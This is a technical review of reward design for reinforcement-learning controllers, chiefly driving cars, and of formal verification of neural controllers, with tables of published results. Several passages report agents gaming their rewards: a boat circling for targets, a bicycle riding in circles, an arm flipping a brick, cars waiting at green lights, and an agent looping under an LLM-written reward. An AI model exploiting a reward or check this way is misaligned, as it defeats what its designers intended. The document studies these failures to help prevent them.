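P is the number of pairs of trajectories that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. Complete agreement scores 1 and complete reversal scores −1. The survival reward agrees with the designer on seven of the ten pairs, reverses two and ties one, so it scores 0.53. The progress reward reverses three and scores 0.40, and the third reward scores 1. The score weights all pairs equally, so the designer should also look at which ones are reversed. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the task never ends and all trajectories start from the same distribution of states.

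The score seems to help people tune reward weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights of a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Everyone saw each clip's return, and six also saw the score. Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were tiny, and results varied widely within them. Even with the score, participants changed the weights 44 times on average.

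### How much risk the reward accepts

A reward can rank single drives correctly and still tolerate far too many crashes. In 2021, Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a test for this. It finds the share p of drives that must succeed before driving returns as much on average as standing still:

G(still) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With the third reward in the table, a crash halfway through the episode returns 490 − 1,000 = −510 points, so the equation gives p = 510/1,510, or 34%. A car that crashes on almost two drives out of three, hitting a wall about once every 24 metres, therefore scores the same as one that stays parked.

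Requiring 999 successful drives for each crash would take a crash penalty of about a million points, which would bring back the training problems that enormous penalties cause. Knox and colleagues argue that the task reward should still reflect the acceptable risk, despite the common objection that a half-trained policy would not move under a strict crash penalty. They suggest starting training with a small crash weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

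### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They developed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

| Check | What counts as failure | Result of the review |
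|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward hints at how to drive, with no assurance that the hints are harmless | 13 of 19 papers gave such hints, and 2 more arguably did |
| Order of preference | The returns contradict an order on which people agree | 7 of 9 rewards put a crash halfway above not moving |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | All 9 accepted more than a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17 causes |
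| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy increases its return through unwanted behaviour | No catastrophic case, but one racing car kept to the middle of the track at the expense of a better line |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | Two terms measure the same thing, such as collisions and repair costs | No count |
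| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward by watching trained policies | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the full reward, discount factor, end conditions or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

The original reward of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, could favour crashing over staying parked. It gave 1 point per metre and penalised collision damage, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of only 0.00002. For a one-kilometre route, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 1,003 for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. Crashing lowers the return almost entirely because the car misses the points for the second half of the route.

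Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, the break-even point was one collision per 1.02 kilometres, which is 4,666 times the collision rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for the drunk teenagers. These figures depend on assumptions about routes and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. Arriving safely still had the highest return, so the results do not mean that the trained cars crashed on purpose. The danger arises when a policy cannot yet drive safely, or when conditions are so bad that it should not drive at all.

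Knox and colleagues' advice on shaping is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A penalty for changing lanes specifies how to drive, and it discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with a separate statement of the task reward, so nobody could check whether the shaping had changed the task.

Trial and error is harder to avoid. Its main danger is that the reward ends up suited to one algorithm and one length of training. Ivanov and colleagues also needed several attempts at the reward for the F1/10 car, but they judged each by whether verification succeeded, which is a stricter standard than whether the driving looked good. Knox and colleagues suggest giving weights a firmer basis by expressing every outcome in money. For fatal accidents, designers could use the US Department of Transportation's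 2020 value of a statistical life, $11.6 million.

Even a sensible measure of outcomes can fail a ranking test. Most passengers would prefer a taxi that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off to one that stops halfway through every trip. A reward proportional to the distance covered gives both taxis the same average return.

### Driving rewards since the review

Later surveys describe much the same situation. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that researchers still pay too little attention to reward design, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that experiments usually compare only a few hand-made variants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows how two reasonable terms can combine badly. A bonus for staying near the lane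 centre and a safety reward can together leave a car following slow traffic indefinitely. The survey still considers shaping useful until a better method is available. Rewards that sum many terms also remain in use. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) combines progress, lane position, heading, speed, collisions and several other terms.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, went the other way. Their reward for each step in CARLA is

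r = (percentage of the route covered in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward when the agent commits faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode, with T = 1. No policy can collect more than 100 points, so the agent cannot keep gaining reward by repeating a manoeuvre.

They compared it with the reward of Roach, an earlier driving system, which adds up terms for the desired speed, position and heading. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The batch size is the number of samples used for each policy update.

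| Reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, sum of terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger batch, cars trained on the Roach reward often stood still, collecting points for good position and heading. Cars trained on the simpler reward kept improving with scale and reached a driving score of 64 after 300 million samples.

It still fails the comparison between crashing and standing still, because a car that crashes halfway keeps 50 points and loses 1, while a parked car gets nothing. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept T small so that the policy would not be punished for starting to drive. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but whether a real car is safe enough to set off should not depend on the reward.

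### Telling a stalled search from a wrong reward

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng (2018) uses the name "optimisation verification test" for comparing a misbehaving policy's return with a better policy's. In his example, a helicopter has to land with its engine off, and the better landing is a human pilot's.

A hand-written controller can replace the pilot. Suppose the trained racing car weaves down a straight hallway with its steering angle always 5 degrees left or right, while a simple controller drives straight. At γ = 0.99, the simple controller earns a return of 1,000 points and the trained policy earns 875, so the reward function ranks them correctly and training has stalled. If the software computes the steering angle in radians, the returns are 1,000 and 999.96. The order is still right, but the size of the gap also matters, because the critic would have to distinguish returns that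 differ by 0.04 points in 1,000.

| Return of the better policy | Likely fault | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly higher | Stalled search | Explore more, start training from the better policy, phase in the penalties, or add potential-based guidance |
| Higher by a tiny margin | A term too weak to learn from | Raise its weight, after checking the units |
| Equal or lower | Wrong reward | Find the term from which the learned policy profits, change it, and rank the trajectories again |

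Both policies need the same starting states, discount factor and time limit, and the trained one should run without exploration noise. Ng advises applying the test to many failures and counting how often each fault occurs. For the car, this could mean testing from a hundred starting positions. The better policy does not have to be optimal, but a clumsy one can give a misleading result. For example, the full-lock turn returned less than a crash at γ = 0.9. A favourable result covers only the behaviour tested, and with longer training the agent may still find a loophole with a higher return than either policy.

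Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded drive, changing it just enough to remove the unwanted behaviour, and computing the return of each version. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole, and comparing the two returns term by term shows which term is faulty.

### What to log during training

The total return alone can hide a loophole. In the first table, the car that crashes on step 90 under the survival reward collects 890 points for survival and loses 100 for the crash, and its total of 790 would look healthy on a training curve. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends recording statistics for each term, since a policy may settle on whichever term is easiest to increase. It also suggests multiplying terms, as the CaRL reward does, instead of adding them, or reducing the weight of auxiliary terms over time.

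The log should also include outcome measures that are not part of the reward. For the racing car, these could be the share of episodes that end in a crash, the distance covered, the smallest distance from a wall and the average squared change in steering. If the return rises while these measures get worse, the reward is probably wrong. If the return and the measures all level off while performance is still poor, the next step is the comparison with a better policy. Several measures are safer than one, because an agent that circles to collect a bonus, as on the 2026 grids, can also have a low crash rate. Adding one of these measures to the reward may improve the reward, but the measure is then no longer an independent check.

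Papers should report both the return and measures of behavior such as collision rate. Knox and colleagues studied eight shaped rewards in detail and found the return reported for only three. For the other five, a reader cannot tell whether frequent collisions were caused by the algorithm or the reward. Watching recordings of the agent also helps, since some faults do not affect any of the logged numbers.

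### Loopholes that controllers have found

A real experiment produced behaviour like that of Klassen's cyclist, who gains points by riding back and forth. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

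Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described a similar case in 2016, in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players. The humans raced properly and scored less, so by Ng's test the reward is at fault.

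An agent can exploit a loophole without repeating an action in a loop. In 2017, Ivaylo Popov and colleagues wanted a simulated robot arm to lift a red brick and place it on a blue one. One of their rewards depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the arm earned it by turning the brick upside down. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, the humanoid that lunged at its target and collapsed likewise exploited a success condition that only required touching the target.

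A subtler case arose with the Roach reward, which gives points for matching a desired speed that is zero at a red light. Some of the cars that Jaeger and colleagues trained learned to wait at green lights too, because they would earn points for standing still once the light turned red. In many training runs this habit eventually disappeared, which suggests that it was a local optimum. But the finished policies still slowed down before green lights, apparently to catch the next red one, which points to a fault in the reward itself.

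### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write a reward function in code from a description of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines how these rewards fail. In its main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for nine grid tasks and four simulated robots, and PPO trained agents with them. In the repair version, a short trial run followed each attempt. The language model then received the results, along with warnings about likely faults, and could revise its code in up to three rounds. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs for four of the grid tasks.

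| Task | No added reward | First attempt | With repairs | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Cross lava through a gap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On the last two tasks, every added reward lowered the average success rate, including those written by people.

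The most damaging fault was giving too many small rewards. One reward function for the key-and-door task gave 0.02 points for each step forward, so fifty steps earned a full point, as much as the maximum reward for the task itself. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. In other cases the language model made errors about the software, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A complete description of the interface eliminated these errors in later tests.

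Repairs add less when the first attempt has the same help. On the corridor task, a language model given only the success rate and average reward reached 12% success. Adding a general list of common faults raised this to 71%, so much of the benefit came from the list rather than from diagnosing the particular reward. When the first attempt also had the list and the full interface description, repairs brought no statistically reliable gain on either of two tasks with any of three language models. The largest difference was on the corridor task with Claude Opus 5, where success rose from 84% to almost 100%.

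Automatic diagnosis can also do harm. The software warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The walking and running tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero and gave the warning in every round. The language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward function. On Hopper, the repaired rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 for the standard reward after the same number of training episodes. A warning based on the trend in returns instead stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the robots' performance.

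### Searching for a reward automatically

In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) let a language-model agent read the complete record of earlier rewards, including each term's training curve and any error messages, and decide what to try next. Separate software trains a policy on every candidate reward and scores the result. The agent cannot run this software or alter the recorded scores.

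For four walking tasks with simulated robots, the score is the error in following a commanded speed, plus a penalty for falling. The penalty equals the commanded speed for each step lost to the fall. Without it, falling early could look like good control. Suppose two robots should walk at 1 metre per second for 1,000 steps. One is off by 0.2 metres per second throughout, while the other is off by 0.1 and falls after 100 steps. Averaged over only the steps each robot completes, the one that falls has the smaller error. With the penalty, its average over the full episode is 0.91, compared with 0.2 for the robot that keeps walking.

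This score still penalizes a fall about as much as standing still, because a motionless robot is also off by the full commanded speed. That may be adequate for comparing walking policies in a simulator, but a designer who considers falling worse than stopping would need a larger penalty for falls.

The agent had 72 attempts at each walking task, and each attempt took more than an hour of training on average. It led early on, but five older search methods closed most of the gap by the end. Its advantage was larger on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, where its best rewards led to an average success rate of 92%, compared with 64% to 79% for the other methods. Using success as the only reward led to a success rate of 1%. On traffic lights, where delays provide feedback at every step, all the methods performed about equally well. The agent also depended on a capable language model, and it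 achieved almost nothing with one that lacked explicit reasoning.

Automated search therefore helps most where the task's own feedback is rare, but it is still trial and error on a larger scale. During the search, Li and colleagues trained every candidate with the same algorithm and random seed, so a reward found this way may suit that set-up better than others, although they later retrained the winners with five other seeds. The record is also only text, so the agent cannot see when a robot earns a good score by moving unnaturally.

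The designer still has to choose the score, and the search will exploit a flaw in it just as a policy exploits a flaw in a reward, so the score should pass the same ranking test. For the racing car, a penalty based only on the distance lost after a crash would be the same for hitting the wall as for parking at that point, so the score would need a separate collision penalty.

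## Preparing the controller for formal verification

Tests reveal faults only in the drives that somebody runs, while formal verification covers every drive from a given set of starting states, though only in a mathematical model of the car. For verification to succeed, the software must compute tight enough bounds on the car's possible states, which depends largely on the controller.

### How software bounds the reachable set

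At each of the 70 steps in the racing car's scenario, the verification software starts with a set that contains every state the car could be in and works its way round the control loop:

1. It computes the range of distances that each lidar beam could measure from those states.
2. It bounds the steering angles that the network could output for such distances.
3. It uses the equations of motion to bound the states that the car could reach before the next decision.

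The result is the starting set for the next step. If no state along the way lies within 30 centimetres of a wall, the car is safe from every starting state.

No general algorithm can compute these sets exactly for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions. The software instead computes outer bounds, which contain every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If a bound touches the wall, the controller may be unsafe, or the bound may be too loose.

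The linear-quadratic example, x′ = x + u with u = −Kx, shows how a bound becomes loose. Let x lie between −1 and 1 and let K be 0.27, so that u lies between −0.27 and 0.27. Interval arithmetic keeps only the lower and upper limits of each quantity, so it adds the limits of x and u and puts the next x between −1.27 and 1.27. But x = 1 and u = 0.27 never occur together, because the controller outputs u = −0.27 when x = 1. The true range is −0.73 to 0.73. Each step multiplies the computed width by 1 + K and the true width by 1 − K.

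| After ten steps | K = 0.27 | K = 0.916 |
|---|---|---|
| True width | 4% of the original | Almost zero |
| Width by interval arithmetic | 11 times the original | 670 times the original |

The steeper controller removes the error faster, but its bound is about 60 times as wide. For a nonlinear controller, the Lipschitz constant L replaces K in the worst case.

Taylor models reduce this error by tracking how x and u are linked. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. The software writes both the state and the input as polynomials in the starting state x₀. In the example, x₀ and −0.27x₀ add up to 0.73x₀, which is exact.

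A neural network is not a polynomial, so every step adds some approximation error e to the remainder. The remainder is a plain interval, and the old problem returns on a smaller scale. Its width r grows according to

r′ = (1 + K) · r + e

After ten steps, the error is 37e for the gentle controller and about 730e for the steep one. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) explains that once remainders are large, Taylor models behave like interval arithmetic and the error accumulates rapidly.

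A common countermeasure is shrink wrapping, which replaces the polynomial and its remainder with a new polynomial that covers both. With a single variable, this adds no error. If the software applied shrink wrapping after every step of the example, the width would follow w′ = (1 − K) · w + e and stay small for both controllers. With several variables, the simplest version draws a box around the set, and if the set is long and tilted, the box contains many states the system cannot reach. Le and colleagues report that this extra error increases dramatically in high dimensions.

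Reducing the approximation error e itself also helps. A network whose output bends sharply is hard to approximate over a wide range of inputs. For a straight-line fit, the error grows with the square of that range, so halving the starting set cuts the error to about a quarter. Verification software therefore often divides the starting set into small pieces and verifies each one separately, which requires many more runs.

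### Steepness and verification time

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) blended two existing controllers for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system, and trained two networks to imitate the blend. One was trained only to copy it. The other was also trained on deliberately disturbed states, with a penalty on large weights, which lowered the Lipschitz constant from 20.5 to 7.6.

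The software then computed an invariant set for each network, a set of states that the oscillator never leaves. This took around 11 hours for the steeper network and 32 minutes for the gentler one. The gentler network also kept the oscillator safe for slightly more starting states (98.8% against 98.4%) and used 9% less control effort.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the polynomials that approximate the network. A steeper network needs polynomials of higher degree, a finer division of the state space and more sample points. If the error depends on slope times spacing, a Lipschitz constant 2.7 times as large needs points 2.7 times as close together, which in two dimensions means about seven times as many points. In a second, three-variable system, the constants were only 12.1 and 7.1. The software ran out of memory after 12 steps with the steeper network but finished within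 minutes with the less steep one.

Each comparison involves a single pair of networks, and the reported constants are products of one bound per layer, which can be far above the true steepness. The reward, which included a penalty for unsafe states and a term for control effort, did not cause the difference, because both networks imitated the same blend. The result therefore supports smoothing the network, by whatever means, but is not evidence for or against any particular reward term.

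Some tasks need a steep controller. *Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied a car approaching a slower one. In the model's units, the lead car drives at 40, the following car starts at a speed between 48 and 52, and the gap starts between 122 and 124. The gap must stay above 120 and then widen to about 150.

From the worst starting point, the car must lose a closing speed of 12 within a distance of 2, which takes an average deceleration of 36. A standard linear-quadratic controller with gains of 0.32 on the gap and 0.68 on the speed begins with a deceleration of only about 19, and the software found it unsafe. The two linear controllers that passed verification had combined gains three to four times as large. A designer who had smoothed this controller to make the proof easier would have made it brake too gently to avoid a crash.

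A linear controller can be steep and still easy to verify because its formula, unlike a neural network's, needs no approximation. When Wang and colleagues tried to train a network for the whole cruise-control manoeuvre, the bounds over 75 steps became too loose to be useful. They avoided this problem by using a network to brake for the first six steps and a linear controller for the rest. The same approach might suit other systems that need a sharp reaction only briefly.

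### Verifying the racing car

Ivanov and colleagues verified their networks with Verisig, which rewrites a network with smooth activation functions as a hybrid system. The tool Flow* can then use Taylor models to bound the reachable states of the network and the car together.

The lidar makes this much harder than it is for the oscillator. When a beam runs almost parallel to a wall, its reading is very sensitive to the car's heading. If the wall is 75 centimetres to the side, a beam that meets it at 10 degrees measures 4.3 metres, while one at 11 degrees measures 3.9 metres. One degree of uncertainty in the heading changes this reading by 39 centimetres, but changes the reading of a beam that meets the wall head-on by only a fraction of a millimetre. Near a corner, the same beam might hit either of two walls. The software has to follow each possibility as a separate path, and the number of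 paths grows exponentially with the number of beams.

The table summarises the published results. The software first divided the 20-centimetre starting band into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide. If the proof failed, it reduced the width to 0.2 centimetres, and then to 0.1 if the proof failed again. It stopped work on a network after 10 hours at the smallest width.

| Algorithm, neurons per layer, beams | Networks verified | Width of pieces | Average time per piece | Share of time spent on the network |
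|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64, 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 and 0.5 cm | 1.1–1.6 hours | 8–9% |
| DDPG, 128, 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 4.5–4.7 hours | 17% |
| TD3, 64, 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.3–2.4 hours | 8–12% |
| TD3, 128, 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 3.8–6.4 hours | 19–20% |
| TD3, 64, 41 | 1 of 1, with gaps | 0.2 cm | 3.3 hours | 5% |
| TD3, 128, 41 | 0 of 1 | | | |
| TD3, 64 and 128, 61 | 0 of 2 | | | |

A band of 20 centimetres contains 40 pieces of the larger size or 100 of the middle size. The total computing time for one network therefore ranged from about 53 hours to more than 19 days, although an 80-core machine could process many pieces at once. Dividing the band was practical because it has only one dimension. If the heading had been uncertain too, dividing it just as finely would have squared the number of pieces.

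The 41-beam proof covers all but four millimetres of the starting band, because the team stopped two of its 100 pieces that were still unfinished after 24 hours.

Ivanov and colleagues put the network's share of the verification time at roughly 10%, which fits the smaller networks but is too low for the larger ones. In both cases, the car and its lidar accounted for at least four fifths of the time, so removing lidar beams may speed up the proof more than removing neurons.

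The training algorithm affected how easily the networks could be verified. All six TD3 networks with 21 beams passed with the widest pieces, while two of the six DDPG networks failed altogether and three of the others needed narrower pieces. Sensitivity to the starting position may explain the difference, since two of the DDPG networks produced drastically different paths from neighbouring positions in simulated drives. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a large but smooth network can be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one. The table supports this, since with 21 beams all three large TD3 networks passed and one of the small DDPG networks did not.

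In an earlier preprint by Ivanov and colleagues, only 7 of the 12 networks with 21 beams passed, compared with 10 in the published version. None of the large DDPG networks finished, and the software crashed on one of the large TD3 networks. The other two large TD3 networks needed only 1.0 and 1.7 hours per piece, far less than in the published version. Both versions show the same pattern by algorithm, but the exact times deserve little weight.

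Ivanov and colleagues trained all of these networks with the same reward, which included the input penalty, so they did not test whether the penalty made verification easier. The networks ranged from easy to impossible to verify, so the penalty alone was not enough to make a network verifiable. A proper test would require training several networks at each of several penalty weights, with everything else fixed, and comparing the widths of the pieces and the verification times. It would also have to include penalties that apply in turns, where the penalty in this study was switched off.

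### From the model to a real hallway

The twelve networks with 21 beams then steered the real car through a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each made ten runs of seven seconds with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with none covered. A shiny surface can deflect a laser beam so that it never returns to the lidar, which then registers open space where there is a wall. The table gives the share of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

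| Networks | Reflective surfaces covered | Unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (4) | 35 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| DDPG, not verified (2) | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| TD3, verified (6) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, 91% of the runs were safe, and lidar faults that the covers had not eliminated caused the remaining crashes. More than 90% of the undeflected beams were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction, so the model was accurate when the lidar worked.

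Ivanov and colleagues write that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in the covered hallway. Their own figures do not show this, because the two networks that failed verification did as well there as the ten that passed. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network crashed in all ten runs, while one of the unverified networks was safe in eight. The proofs were still correct. They assumed that every beam measures the distance to a wall, and in this hallway some beams did not. (In the preprint, one TD3 network has nine safe runs in the unmodified hallway instead of five, which would make the TD3 total 54 of 60.)

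The team reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random beams around the turn. Four networks tested this way were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated drives. In the real hallway, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. Simulating likely sensor faults is therefore an easy way to find the weakest networks before anyone builds a track.

Neither algorithm could train a network to withstand these faults, even though the team varied the starting positions and added measurement noise. Ordinary noise changes a reading by centimetres, whereas a lost beam can change it by several metres.

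A small Lipschitz constant cannot solve this either. Suppose five beams each jump by 4 metres and the steering should change by at most 1 degree. The scan changes by 4 · √5 = 8.9 metres, so the constant must not exceed 0.11 degrees per metre. But with 21 beams and a range of 5 metres, two scans can differ by at most 5 · √21 = 22.9 metres, so the network could vary its steering by at most 2.6 degrees in total, which is too little to get round the corner. Ivanov and colleagues suggest networks with memory, which could detect that a wall has vanished from one scan to the next.

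### Bounds on actions and proofs about the whole system

Some verification results concern only the network. For example, they guarantee that its steering angle stays between 3 and 5 degrees if every lidar reading is off by at most a centimetre. This does not guarantee that the car will avoid the walls, because that also depends on its speed, its position and all later decisions.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses output bounds to assess a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal among eight obstacles. Its training method, VIA, builds on TD3 and limits the average cost of the worst episodes instead of the average over all episodes. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step within half a metre of an obstacle. If nine out of ten episodes have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost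 of 15, the overall average is 1.5, which meets a limit of 10, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes is 15, which exceeds it.

After training, the Taylor-model tool POLAR computed guaranteed bounds on the robot's forward speed and turning rate for small errors in the observation. The team then simulated nine combinations of speed and turning rate within these bounds for one control interval and checked for collisions. The last column of the table gives the share of states that passed. RCPO, WCSAC and CVaR-CPO are earlier methods.

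| Method | What it limits | Episodes with a collision | Average cost | States that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 15.0% | | 98.4% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | Worst episodes | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | Worst episodes | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | Worst episodes | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

RCPO had a lower average cost than VIA but more collisions and fewer states that passed verification, so average cost alone can be misleading. He et al. also conclude that training on the worst episodes makes policies much easier to verify. The other results do not support this, since both older worst-case methods did worse than plain TD3. VIA's advantage may come from something else, perhaps its more stable way of estimating the worst cases.

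The pass rate is also a weak guide to collisions. Plain TD3 had the second-highest pass rate although it collided in 15% of episodes. When VIA moved to a real robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of runs, while the pass rate stayed almost the same at 99.2%. One reason is that the check covers only the next control interval, so a robot can pass it until just before a crash. At roughly 90 states per drive, even a 99.1% pass rate means almost one failed state per drive on average. He and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers the bounds on the actions, and that the collision check is a sampled test, not a proof of safety.

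Checking individual decisions can prove the whole system safe if the rule they must satisfy accounts for what could happen later. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) presents such a rule for a car following another on a single-lane highway. The rule allows an action only if the car could still stop in time afterwards, even if the car in front braked as hard as possible.

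Suppose both cars brake at 5 metres per second squared, the front car drives at 20 metres per second and the following car at 30. They need 40 and 90 metres to stop, respectively, so the following car must be more than 50 metres plus one car length behind. If it decides once a second, holding its speed for that second adds 30 metres to the required distance, and accelerating at 5 metres per second squared adds 65. So at a distance of 70 metres plus one car length, the following car is only permitted to brake.

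KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, showed that a car that always obeys this rule never hits the car in front, however long the trip. The remaining step is to show that the network obeys the rule for every possible input. This step involves only the network and needs no chain of reachable sets, so errors cannot build up from step to step. The hard part is finding the rule, which requires a model simple enough for a person to reason about. Finding one would be much harder for a lidar-guided car in a hallway.

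Prebet and colleagues trained a network in the simulator highway-env and checked it against the rule. The verification software found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network chose a forbidden action. Simulations that started in these regions produced 538 crashes under normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. The simulator's traffic rarely brakes hard, so the network had hardly ever encountered this situation in training, and a crash penalty can discourage only the kinds of crashes that happen during training.

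The study also found disagreements between the model and the simulator. In the simulator's default settings, "brake" lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car doing 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and speeds up. The simulator also moves the cars in coarse time steps. In a few hundred crashes, the car had braked fully, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when the team used finer steps. A designer should compare the model with the simulator before comparing either with the real car, because a network trained under one set of rules may fail a proof about another.

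### When verification fails

Verification can fail because the controller is unsafe or because the bound is too loose, and the two problems need different fixes. Falsification, which searches for a starting state from which the model actually crashes, can sometimes tell them apart. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes it as an effective way to find bugs. It usually takes much less computation than a proof, so it makes sense to try it first. If the search finds no crash, either problem is still possible.

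Prebet and colleagues responded to real faults in the highway car's controller by retraining on the situations that went wrong. In the new training runs, a crash was avoidable in 80% of the starting states, and other cars had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons. With the new network, the car did not crash in 1,000 test drives in which the car in front braked. Verification still found 11,059 regions of forbidden actions, and simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic.

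A software filter that checked each action against the rule and replaced forbidden ones worked better. With the first network, it reduced crashes behind a braking car from 99.6% of test drives to none and raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. Qian and Mitsch recommend this filter, called a shield, for their trains and cars. It requires a safe fallback action and enough onboard computing power, but no proof about the network.

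Training can also use the verifier. In *Verification in the Loop*, the training program changes the controller's parameters slightly in both directions, recomputes the reachable set each time and measures its distance from the unsafe region and from the goal. It uses these distances to update the parameters. The cruise controllers passed verification after about 60 updates. A network trained with DDPG was safe from 99.8% of the starting states tested, but the bounds on its reachable set grew so large after about ten steps that verification was inconclusive. Verifying during training is slow, however, and each update for the oscillator took about a minute and a half or more with a network of only two hidden neurons.

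*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs a finished controller instead of retraining it. ReachECO follows the reachable set forward until it finds a possible failure, then looks for a different action that avoids it. If no such action exists, the mistake must have happened earlier, so the method goes back one step and searches again. For example, a car moving too fast to stop should have braked sooner. ReachECO also records the states from which failure is inevitable, so that later searches can avoid them.

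Verification does not in itself require a smooth controller, although smoothness helps tools that approximate the network by polynomials. ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and always give the same action within a cell. The action jumps at every border between cells, so these controllers have no finite Lipschitz constant, yet they are comparatively easy to verify. The action within a cell is known exactly and needs no approximation, and the software splits any set that crosses a border.

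The method repaired all five controllers in another cruise-control task and proved that they stay safe indefinitely. The table compares it with two alternatives that were also given the exact set of hopeless states.

| Method | Time for repair and proof | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 seconds | 8% |
| Retraining the same kind of controller on its failures | 25 seconds | 97% |
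| Retraining an ordinary network on its failures | 29 minutes | 48% |

ReachECO took 19 seconds without information about the hopeless states and with full braking as its only repair. Another 200,000 steps of reinforcement learning produced no controller that passed. The repairs did not make the controllers worse at the task, since their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 points.

In a third task, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 drives, but verification failed after three steps. Changing the action in 39 cells was enough for a proof. Kresse and colleagues point out that these cells may have led to rare crashes that the drives missed or may only have made the bound too loose, and the designer does not need to find out which.

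### What the tools can handle

Recent studies still work with small systems, as a comparison of run times shows. The studies used different computers, so only the orders of magnitude are comparable.

| Source | Controller | What the software computed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanov and colleagues | Two layers of 128 neurons, 21 beams | Seven seconds of driving from a 0.5 cm piece | 4–6 hours |
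| Le and colleagues | Optimisation by gradient descent, no network | Five seconds of flight for a drone in a plane | 1.2 hours |
| Le and colleagues | The same | Five seconds of balancing a pole on a cart | 5.4 hours |
| He and colleagues | Hidden layers of 26 neurons | Bounds on the action in one state | 2.5 seconds |
| Prebet and colleagues | Two layers of 16 neurons | All violations of a rule for single decisions | 1.9 hours |

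The drone's starting positions in the second row were within 0.02 mm of each other in each direction, and those of the cart carrying the pole were within 0.1 mm. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to systems with more variables the most important open challenge, and their bounds were partly tailored to each task.

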